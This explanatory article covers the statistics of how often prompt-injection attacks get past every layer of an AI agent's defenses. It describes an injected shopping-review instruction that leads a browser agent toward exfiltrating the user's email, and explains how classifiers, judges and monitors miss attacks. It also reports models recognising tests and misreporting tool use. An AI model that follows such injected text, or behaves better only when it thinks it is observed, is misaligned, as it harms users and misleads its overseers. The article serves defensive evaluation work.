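# Estimating how often attacks get through every layer of an AI agent's defenses

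## What is the end-to-end failure rate of a layered defense?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task ends. Some of these actions are irreversible, like deleting a database or transferring money. Much of the model's input comes from strangers, through web pages, emails and shared files. An attacker can plant an instruction in this text, hoping that the agent will act on it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

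No single safeguard stops every such attack, so developers use several. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both recommend this (*DefenseComposer*, 2026). A layered defense, or stack, is a set of safeguards arranged so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. A full breach is an attack that gets past every safeguard and causes the harm they were meant to prevent. The end-to-end failure rate is the probability that an attack, drawn from a stated population of attacks, becomes a full breach. This probability is harder to estimate when the defense is better, because there are fewer breaches to count.

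### The layers, and one attack on its way through them

The model itself is a layer, which developers train on known attacks. They also mark untrusted text so that the model gives it less weight than the user's instructions. An input filter, usually a separate classifier, scans pages, files and tool results for planted instructions. Other layers check the actions that the model proposes. Some of these layers apply fixed rules. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a rule layer of 174 text patterns that return allow, warn, block or review. Others use judge models, which return a verdict on the proposed action.

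Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage once the model has followed an attacker's instructions. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare agents in which a proxy keeps raw passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, network rules block traffic to unapproved destinations, and a sandbox contains any code the agent runs. These controls operate outside the model, so misleading the model with injected text does not bypass them. The last layer is human review, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes mandatory for irreversible actions in its minimal defense stack.

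Google's Chrome browser has most of these layers, and *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes them. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains an instruction to open the user's webmail and send recent messages to an outside address. Chrome is designed to keep content from sites unrelated to the task away from the model, but the review is on the shop's own page, so the model receives it. A classifier checks the page for injections and misses this one. The planning model follows the instruction and proposes opening the webmail site. A separate "critic" model then compares the proposal with the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not the page's text, so the injected instruction cannot reach it directly. The critic would probably veto opening webmail during a T-shirt purchase, but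 suppose it approves. A variant of the same critic must also accept the new site as relevant. Finally, the agent should ask the user before sending a message, and the attacker gets the messages only after the user clicks yes without reading the request.

Some components that look like two layers are really one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage action classifier for the company's programming agent. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reviews only those and can clear them. A dangerous action gets through if either stage allows it. Adding the slower stage therefore raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, but it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. For estimating breaches, the two stages count as a single layer with a miss rate of 5.7% on that test.

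### The definition, and what it averages over

Write *a* for a particular attack, *w(a)* for its share of the attack distribution, and *p(a)* for the probability that every layer misses it and the harm follows. The end-to-end failure rate is the weighted average

P = Σ w(a) · p(a), summed over all attacks *a*.

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the weights. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) states its weights openly. It assumes a large population of users in which a fraction η is adversarial and uses PAIR, a program that makes one language model rewrite a prompt repeatedly until another breaks its safety rules. PAIR succeeds on 5% to 25% of turns in the paper's data. With one adversary per thousand users, the rate over the whole population is 5 to 25 violations per 100,000 turns. With one per ten thousand, the rate is a tenth of that, even though the model and the attacks are the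 same.

Benchmarks use quite different weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they transferred well between models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. Because these attacks had worked before, that average probably overstates the danger of a random web page, but it may understate the danger from someone who writes attacks for this particular model. The weights can matter more than the choice of safeguard. Yang found that the same rule layer missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9% in another, which consisted largely of cloud and infrastructure commands that the rules did not target.

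Chance affects both which attack arrives and how the defended system responds, because the models sample their output from a probability distribution. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that the same prompt can therefore lead to different sequences of actions on different runs, and that a few runs per prompt will mostly show the typical sequences rather than the rare unsafe ones. Judge models add more randomness if they also sample their verdicts.

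The rest of the randomness comes from the environment. A poisoned document may rank first in a search or tenth, and the agent may finish before opening it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that placed injections at different points in a series of tool results. The attack success rate fell from 60% at the first result to 0% at the deepest, partly because models resisted and partly because agents never got that far. The samples were small and the models are now old, so the distinction between these two causes is more useful than the percentages. Testers often remove this source of randomness on purpose. Anthropic has computed its browser attack rates as a share of the attacks that the model encountered, and Lin and colleagues treat the environment's responses as fixed once the model has made its tool calls. This makes comparisons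 between models cleaner, but to get a rate for a real deployment, one has to multiply by the probability that the agent encounters the attack.

Separating the sources of variation also helps in deciding how to allocate test runs. Running one attack a thousand times averages out the variation from sampling and the environment, which gives a good estimate of *p(a)* for that attack but almost no information about the average, P. Running a thousand different attacks once each is far more informative about P.

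### What to count, and what counts as a stop

A failure rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario, and the two can differ widely. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results from an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without additional safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acts, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected number of scenarios with a success would be about 27, because 1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 is roughly 0.67. The successes evidently clustered in some scenarios, and converting a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario requires knowing how they clustered.

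The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. When Anthropic turned on its injection filter for another model, Claude Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small may well be noise, but a reader who saw only one of these measures would think the result was clearer than it was.

Rates per action, task, attacker and year differ for similar reasons. A task can involve hundreds of actions, and a persistent attacker makes many attempts. A yearly figure also depends on how many attacks arrive. At one breach per million attacks and ten million attacks a year, the expected number of breaches is ten. This expected number is the same whether or not the attacks are related, but the chance of *at least one* breach is not. Suppose an email with a hidden instruction reaches a thousand inboxes, each with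 an agent that summarizes it, and the breach rate is 0.1% per inbox. The expected number of breaches is one. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. If the email's wording works on either all the agents or none, the chance is 0.1%, but any breach affects all thousand inboxes.

Then there is the question of what to do with an action that a layer neither allows nor blocks but passes to a human. In Yang's data, one judge model let through 8 of 560 actions that it should have blocked and marked another 47 for review. If a review counts as a stop, the judge's miss rate is 1.4%, and it looks like the most accurate judge of the four. If it does not, the miss rate is 9.8% and the judge is ordinary. Five of the study's conclusions reversed with this one convention. The true figure lies somewhere between and depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer stops a fraction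 *h* of the dangerous actions that reach them, the miss rate of judge and reviewer together is

(8 + 47 · (1 − h)) / 560.

The study had no data on *h*. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. The remaining 7% is not an estimate of *h*, because most of those prompts presumably concern harmless actions, but someone who approves out of habit will have an *h* near zero. Deployments also differ in whether there is a user to ask. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode stops and asks the user. If the agent is running without an interface, the software ends the process instead, which counts as a stop under any definition.

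### The chain rule and a running example

Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the events that the first, second and third layers miss an attack. The probability that all three miss, the joint miss rate, is

P(M₁ and M₂ and M₃) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 10,000 attacks arrive and the first layer misses 500 of them. The second layer receives only those 500 and misses 50. The third misses 5 of the 50. The factors are 5%, 10% and 10%, and their product is 5 in 10,000. This is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whether or not the layers are related, as long as each later factor is a conditional miss rate, meaning the share a layer misses of the attacks that all earlier layers missed.

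Testers tend to lack these conditional miss rates. Developers usually test each layer alone on every attack in a test set, but the attacks that get past the first layer are a selected group and may be harder for the second layer to catch too. Measuring the conditional rates directly takes many attacks, because a first layer that misses 1% of attacks lets through only one in a hundred to test the next. Layers can also change each other's behavior. The input filter in auto mode, for instance, blocks nothing and only adds a warning to the model's input, so the model's miss rate with the filter differs from its miss rate without it. *DefenseComposer*, which put 13 defenses into a common test system, traces most of the failures it audited on legitimate tasks to interactions between defenses that each worked as intended alone. Testers therefore have to measure conditional rates with all the layers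 in place.

As a running example, suppose three layers guard an agent, and we want to know what share of attacks gets past all three. Of the attacks that arrive, 99% are ordinary, and each layer misses 1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and each layer misses 50% of those. Among attacks of the same type, the layers err independently, so a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more or less likely. All rates are per attack, and no layer escalates to a human. A tester sees whether each layer stopped an attack but isn't told which attacks are hard.

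### The cost of counting breaches directly

The obvious way to find out, for this stack or a real one, is to draw *n* attacks from the attack distribution, run them, and divide the number of full breaches by *n*. This is direct sampling. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the number of breaches follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, which for small *p* is very nearly

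1 / √(np).

The expected number of breaches in *n* runs is *np*, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many breaches occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 breaches, so *n* = 100/*p*. For a rate of one in 100,000, Wang and colleagues give a figure of ten million runs. For one in a million, it is 100 million. If each of those 100 million runs took a minute and cost ten cents, testing a single version of a single stack would take 190 years with the runs done one after another, and would cost $10 million.

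Actual tests are much smaller than this. Anthropic's browser results for Claude Opus 4.5 and its contemporaries rest on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts each. In the Gray Swan test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic counted five breaches in 7,124 runs, which puts the relative error at about 45% even if the runs were independent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. A test of 3,000 independent attempts would find no breaches 99.7% of the time if the defense fails once in a million attacks, and about three-quarters of the time if it fails once in 10,000.

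## What can be concluded when red-teaming finds no full breach?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Against a good defense, a red team may try thousands of attacks without a full breach. Dividing breaches by attempts then gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. But the test does rule out high rates, because a defense that fails often would probably have failed at least once.

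### The upper limit after a clean test

Suppose testers draw *n* attacks independently from the attack distribution, and the end-to-end failure rate is *p*. The chance that none of the attacks becomes a full breach is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When *p* is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so *np* must be about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. Ten thousand clean trials give a limit of 3 in 10,000. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or $300,000 at ten cents each. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which gives a limit of 2.3% per scenario if we treat them as a random sample of what users will meet.

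The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no full breach. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Rates somewhat below the limit also remain quite plausible, since a defense that fails once in 5,000 attacks still passes a test of 10,000 about 14% of the time.

If testers see a few breaches, the standard way to estimate the range of plausible breach rates is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For *k* breaches in *n* trials, its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer breaches would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would. Both come from the binomial distribution, so the method needs no approximation for small counts. One breach in 10,000 trials gives an interval from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The five breaches in 7,124 runs that Anthropic counted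 for Fable 5.1 give 0.02% to 0.16%, a sevenfold range. With no breaches, the upper end is 3.7/*n* instead of the rule of three's 3/*n*, because it is the rate at which seeing no breaches would have a probability of 2.5% instead of 5%.

### How far the prior drives the answer

Calculating the probability that the breach rate p lies below some limit requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over p before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). The parameters *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of breaches and stopped attacks from earlier trials. A test of *n* trials with no full breach multiplies the density by (1 − p)^n, so the updated distribution is also a beta, with *a* unchanged and *b* increased to *b* + *n*. Its mean is a/(a + b + n).

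The table shows how 10,000 trials without a full breach change four priors. Each limit is the rate, in breaches per million attacks, below which 95% of the probability lies.

| Prior | Limit before the test | Limit after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 950,000 | 300 |
| Beta(½, ½), the "Jeffreys" prior, a common default | 994,000 | 192 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | almost 1,000,000 | 0.34 |
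| Beta(1, 999,999), an expert who expects one in a million | 3.00 | 2.97 |

Any of the first three priors could reasonably represent ignorance, yet the limits they lead to differ by a factor of almost 900. The third prior puts nearly half its weight on rates extremely close to zero and nearly half on rates close to one. The clean test eliminates the rates close to one, so the near-certainty of safety that remains comes from the prior. The expert in the last row also ends with an impressive figure, but the test improved it by only 1%.

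### Can testing alone establish a very low rate?

Engineers faced the same question about aircraft software decades ago, when civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts from ignorance and sees a program run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

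Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* attacks all fail after *n* trials without a breach is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Ten thousand such trials give an even chance that the next 10,000 attacks will all fail. If a million attacks arrive next year, the chance that none gets through is about 1%. A different prior would change these figures, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that a prior strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude needs its own evidence.

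In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one machine, or 114 years with 10,000. They made one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but can be tested quickly. If such a system gets one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same amount of testing takes only 16 days.

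Agent defenses are somewhat closer to this exception than flight computers are, since testers can run many copies at once. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had moved the limits. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, though others often credited them with one. But once testers can do millions of runs, other doubts matter more than the number of runs, such as whether the test setup is realistic and detects every failure.

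Other reliability researchers, some at the same London center, have replied with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor can seldom justify a whole prior distribution, but may be able to justify one statement about it, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000." The method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. Write θ for the stated confidence, ε for the rate it refers to, and *b* for the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The worst prior puts weight θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*, so the confidence that the rate is at most *b* after *n* clean trials is at least

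θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with θ = 75%, ε = 1 in 100,000 and *b* = 1 in 10,000. The formula then reaches 95% confidence after about 20,500 clean trials, whereas the rule of three needs 30,000. This saves about a third of the trials, far less than a factor of a thousand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) likewise claims a substantial advantage only where a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before it goes on the road. It is hard to see what would justify a similar belief about a stack of language models facing attacks that nobody has written yet.

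When Salako and Zhao also drop the assumption that the tests are independent, clean results can eventually *lower* confidence. Suppose the same example includes a 1% chance that the rate is just above *b* and that all the tests share one outcome. The worst-case confidence then peaks at about 97.5% after some 55,000 clean trials and falls to 34% after 500,000. A defense that fails once in 100,000 attacks should have failed about five times by then, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that some failures go undetected.

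Some of the missing evidence could come from deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer deploys in stages. Each stage keeps the risk small, and operating without failure during that stage provides evidence to support the next. For an agent, this works only if the developer would notice a breach when it happened.

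### Why red-team attempts are not independent trials

The analysis so far, except for Salako and Zhao's variant, assumes that attacks are drawn independently from the attack distribution. But red teams typically find a promising idea, such as hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation, and try many variations of it. If the stack blocks the idea, it will probably block most of the variations too.

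In the running example, the 1% of attacks that are hard get past all three layers 12.5% of the time, so the overall failure rate is about 12.5 in 10,000. A test of 10,000 independent attacks would almost certainly find a breach, since the chance of seeing none is about 4 in a million. Now suppose the 10,000 attempts come from 50 families of 200, and each family is either entirely ordinary or entirely hard. The chance that none of the 50 is hard is 0.99^50, or about 60%. So the test finds no breach about 60% of the time, and a tester who then applies the rule of three reports an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, about a quarter of the true rate.

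Treating the families as the random draws gives a more realistic limit. Suppose some unknown fraction of families is vulnerable, and a share *s* of the attempts in each vulnerable family succeeds. After 50 families of 200 attempts each with no breach, the limit depends heavily on *s*. If *s* is 100%, the extra attempts in each family add no information, so the test is equivalent to 50 trials and the limit is 5.8%. If *s* is 5%, the limit is 0.29%, still ten times the 0.03% that the rule of three gives. The two limits roughly agree only when *s* is about 0.1%.

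Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same family. When vulnerable families are rare, ρ is close to *s*, so with *s* = 5% the 10,000 attempts are worth about 900 independent ones. Unfortunately, a tester who has seen no breaches can't estimate ρ from the test, because there are no successes whose clustering one could examine.

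A common way to account for clustering also gives no useful margin of error when no run has failed. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents that work with a user's files and tools, computes its margins of error by repeatedly resampling its 76 source tasks, keeping all the cases from each task together. This accounts for the clustering when some runs have failed. If none has, every resample also contains zero failures, so the margin of error comes out as zero.

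Direct evidence shows that failures cluster. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 5,694 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, and sampled five answers to each. For 4,923 prompts, all five answers were safe. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 790 of these prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. The overall share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. The short run therefore estimated the average well but was a poor guide to which prompts were dangerous. The hidden failures also tended to occur among similar prompts. When the researchers ranked the 4,923 prompts by their wording and meaning, using only results from the short run, 41% of the top tenth produced an unsafe answer in the longer run, against 16% overall. The study tested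 single answers from a small model without a layered defense, but similar attacks on an agent seem at least as likely to succeed or fail together.

Red teams choose attacks because they look promising, which can make a clean result stronger evidence that breaches are rare in deployment. If every attack that could succeed makes up at least as large a share of the red team's attempts as of attacks in deployment, then the red team's breach rate is at least as high as the deployed one, and an upper limit on it also applies to deployment. This no longer follows if deployment includes even one effective kind of attack that the team didn't think of, no matter how many times the team tries the familiar kinds.

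Stopping a test because the money has run out doesn't distort the statistics if the timing is unrelated to the results. In practice, a tight budget tends to favor short, cheap attacks over ones that take hundreds of steps, and testers drop lines of attack that don't succeed quickly. They also patch the stack after a breach and try again. Strictly, the count of clean trials should restart after every patch, because the patched stack is a new system and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Reporting only the last, clean campaign is misleading even if the patches did nothing. A stack with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through a 10,000-trial campaign without a breach, so a team that runs 20 such campaigns has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean one.

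### A search for failures gives examples but no rate

Automated red-teaming methods such as PAIR use each result to choose the next attempt. If PAIR succeeds on its 200th attempt, that doesn't mean the defenses fail 1 time in 200, because the first 199 attempts were steps towards the last one rather than samples from the attack distribution.

The search has found one attack *a* for which *p(a)* is high, but the failure rate is an average weighted by *w(a)*, the share of real attacks that look like this one. The search provides no information about that share, which might be one in a thousand or practically zero. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated red-teaming in general. Because red-teaming shifts the distribution towards prompts that work, it shows where and how a model fails but not the probability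 of failure. An unsuccessful search is no easier to interpret, because the defense may be strong or the search may be weak. If the search is weak, counting its failed attempts as clean trials would make the defense look stronger than it is.

Searching for attacks is still useful, because a developer who wants to fix a vulnerability needs the example more than the rate. A tester who wants both has to track how much more often the search produces each attack than the attack distribution would.

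### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach, making its tests as much like ordinary use as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool results or producing forbidden sexual content, and the share of bad responses serves as the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

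The forecasts were fairly good. Across 60 combinations of misbehavior type and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's 2026 summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Where both methods applied and the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in 7. This supports the earlier point about selected attacks. The older prompts also come from real traffic, but because they were chosen for having caused trouble, they are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves.

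For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, although the simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The simulation's largest error was a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which they consider fixable. These differences may be harder to fix for agents, whose work depends on files, websites and other things that keep changing. In a trial with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second model simulated the tools' responses. Given enough information about the original session,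 it produced results that a third model could not distinguish from real ones.

For rare events, the method has the same limits as any direct count. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Discovering a *new* kind of failure takes even more data, because one strange response among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. If there were as many as ten new kinds of misbehavior, each would have to occur at least 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations for an audit of about 700,000 to catch them all with 95% confidence. For the same number of conversations, the rule of three gives 0.43 per 100,000.

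When a category has no cases, the researchers use the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, which is 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of conversations. This keeps their error ratios finite, but as the table of priors showed, the estimate comes largely from the prior. A more basic obstacle to using the method for full breaches is that past traffic contains few attacks, and none of those invented after the release.

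### When the model recognizes the test

Replaying real conversations also gives the model less reason to think it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated deployments. The signs of a test were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

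If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a clean record is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. As an extreme case, suppose the agent's model never follows an injected instruction when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of test runs. Then only about 100 of 10,000 clean runs provide any information about how it acts when it believes the situation is real. Those 100 runs support an upper limit of 3% on the breach rate, a hundred times higher than the 0.03% the tester would report from all 10,000.

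The true loss is probably smaller, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested during a task, or act on the thought if it does. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures count only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they may miss some cases.

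Only layers that contain a model can respond differently because they detect a test. A fixed rule or a network block treats the same action the same way whether or not it is a test. For the model layers, testers could plant attacks in replayed sessions, which would keep most of the surroundings realistic. But an attack that looks like a typical benchmark injection might still reveal the test.

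## When can the miss rates of separate layers be multiplied?

A few thousand attacks are enough to show whether a single filter misses 1% or 2% of them, but perhaps none of those attacks would get through the whole stack. One way to estimate the stack's miss rate is to measure each layer separately and multiply the results. If three layers each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, the stack misses one in a million, a rate that would take millions of attacks to measure directly.

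*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with illustrative detection rates. A model refuses 60% of the injections that users type in directly, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% get through. The miss rates can be multiplied only if they all refer to the same kind of attack. The input classifier has no access to retrieved documents, so adding it lowers the success rate of indirect injections only from 80% to 76%.

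Multiplying is correct if the layers miss independently on the same input, because each layer's miss rate on attacks that the earlier layers missed then equals its miss rate on its own. Darapaneni and colleagues give reasons to doubt that layers miss independently in practice. Text that fools a model may also fool a judge from the same model family, and if the input classifier can't parse an instruction in transliterated Telugu, the output classifier probably can't either.

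The words "on the same input" matter because testers often attack each layer with prompts optimized against that layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that testers can then match results across layers by harmful goal but not by prompt. Suppose a tester finds one prompt that gets a bomb recipe past a filter for odd-looking text, and another that gets the same recipe past a classifier of harmful content. Both layers have failed on the same goal, but the stack may still stop both prompts.

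### The effect of correlation, and the limits on it

For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same attacks, the joint miss rate is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' results, with a miss counted as 1 and a stop as 0. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). The covariance is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that ρ is zero.

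When each layer misses few attacks, even a small correlation between their misses can account for most of the joint miss rate. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, multiplying their miss rates gives a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 11 in 10,000.

The correlation can also be low when the weaker layer adds no protection. Two layers with different miss rates can't have a correlation of 1, because one of them must miss attacks that the other stops. Yang, who measured correlations between AI safeguards, gives the maximum for *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ as √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))). For miss rates of 1% and 10%, the maximum is only 0.30. At that value the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses, so the joint miss rate is 1%, ten times the product of the two rates.

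Even if nothing is known about how the layers' misses depend on each other, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest miss rate of any single layer, because an attack that gets past every layer also gets past the best one. The lower bound for *n* layers is the sum of their miss rates minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative, as it is for any reasonably good layers. Three layers that each miss 1.49% of attacks could therefore have a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to 1.49%.

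Measuring the layers in pairs lowers the upper bound on how often all three miss the same attack, because three layers can't jointly miss more than any two of them do. But pairwise correlations, however precisely measured, don't determine the actual rate. Suppose each pair jointly misses 2,599 attacks in a million. All three layers might miss the same 2,599, or there might be no attack that all three miss.

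Adding a second layer can still help when the two layers' misses are positively correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that it lowers the joint miss rate by the first layer's miss rate, *p*₁, times the share of those misses that the second layer stops, so it helps whenever it stops any of them. They also warn that their identity applies only when both layers examine the same input, so it doesn't apply if one layer rewrites the prompt before the next one sees it.

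### The running example, solved

In the running example, each layer misses 1% of ordinary attacks and half of the 1% of attacks that are hard. Its overall miss rate is therefore

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.49%.

A tester who measures the layers separately finds 1.49% three times and multiplies, which gives about 3.3 breaches per million attacks. The true rate comes from multiplying within each type of attack, where the layers do err independently, and then averaging over the types:

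0.99 × 0.01³ + 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.001251.

That is 1,251 per million, about 380 times the tester's figure. Every measurement that went into the tester's figure was correct.

In the table, each layer removes most of the ordinary attacks that reach it but only half of the hard ones, so hard attacks make up a larger share of what reaches the next layer.

| Attacks that have got past | Number left of 10,000 | Share that are hard | Miss rate of the next layer on them |
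|---|---|---|---|
| No layer yet | 10,000 | 1% | 1.49% |
| One layer | 149 | 34% | 17.4% |
| Two layers | 26 | 96% | 48.1% |
| All three layers | 12.5 | 99.9% | – |

An attack that reaches the third layer is almost certainly a hard one, so a layer that misses 1.49% of attacks in a standalone test misses nearly half of those that reach it in third position. This happens even though the correlation between any two layers is only 0.16.

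If the tester could tell hard attacks from easy ones, multiplying the miss rates within each type would give the exact answer. This is a good reason to report miss rates by language, attack technique and the route through which the attack arrives. This breakdown helps only to the extent that the categories capture what makes attacks hard, because multiplying within a category that mixes easy and hard attacks causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

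### Why separately built components fail together

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make flight software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separately developed versions don't necessarily fail independently.

Their model starts with a function θ(x), the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input *x*. It measures how difficult the input is. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

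E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the average failure rates gives (E[θ])². The variance of θ is never negative, so on average this product is too low unless every input is equally difficult. In the running example, θ is 1% or 50%, and its variance is about 0.002377. For two layers, the variance adds 2,377 per million to the product of 222 per million. For three layers, the joint rate is E[θ³], which gives the 1,251 per million found above.

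The amount of variation in difficulty determines how dependent failures are, so they can be dependent even when no input is very difficult. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99% of inputs make no program fail, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would lower that rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model it falls by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five that independent failures would require.

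These are averages over the programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can do better or worse than the formula predicts. The same is true of a stack that a developer has already built. Its layers may happen to miss different attacks, but the developer would have to test them all on the same set of attacks to find out.

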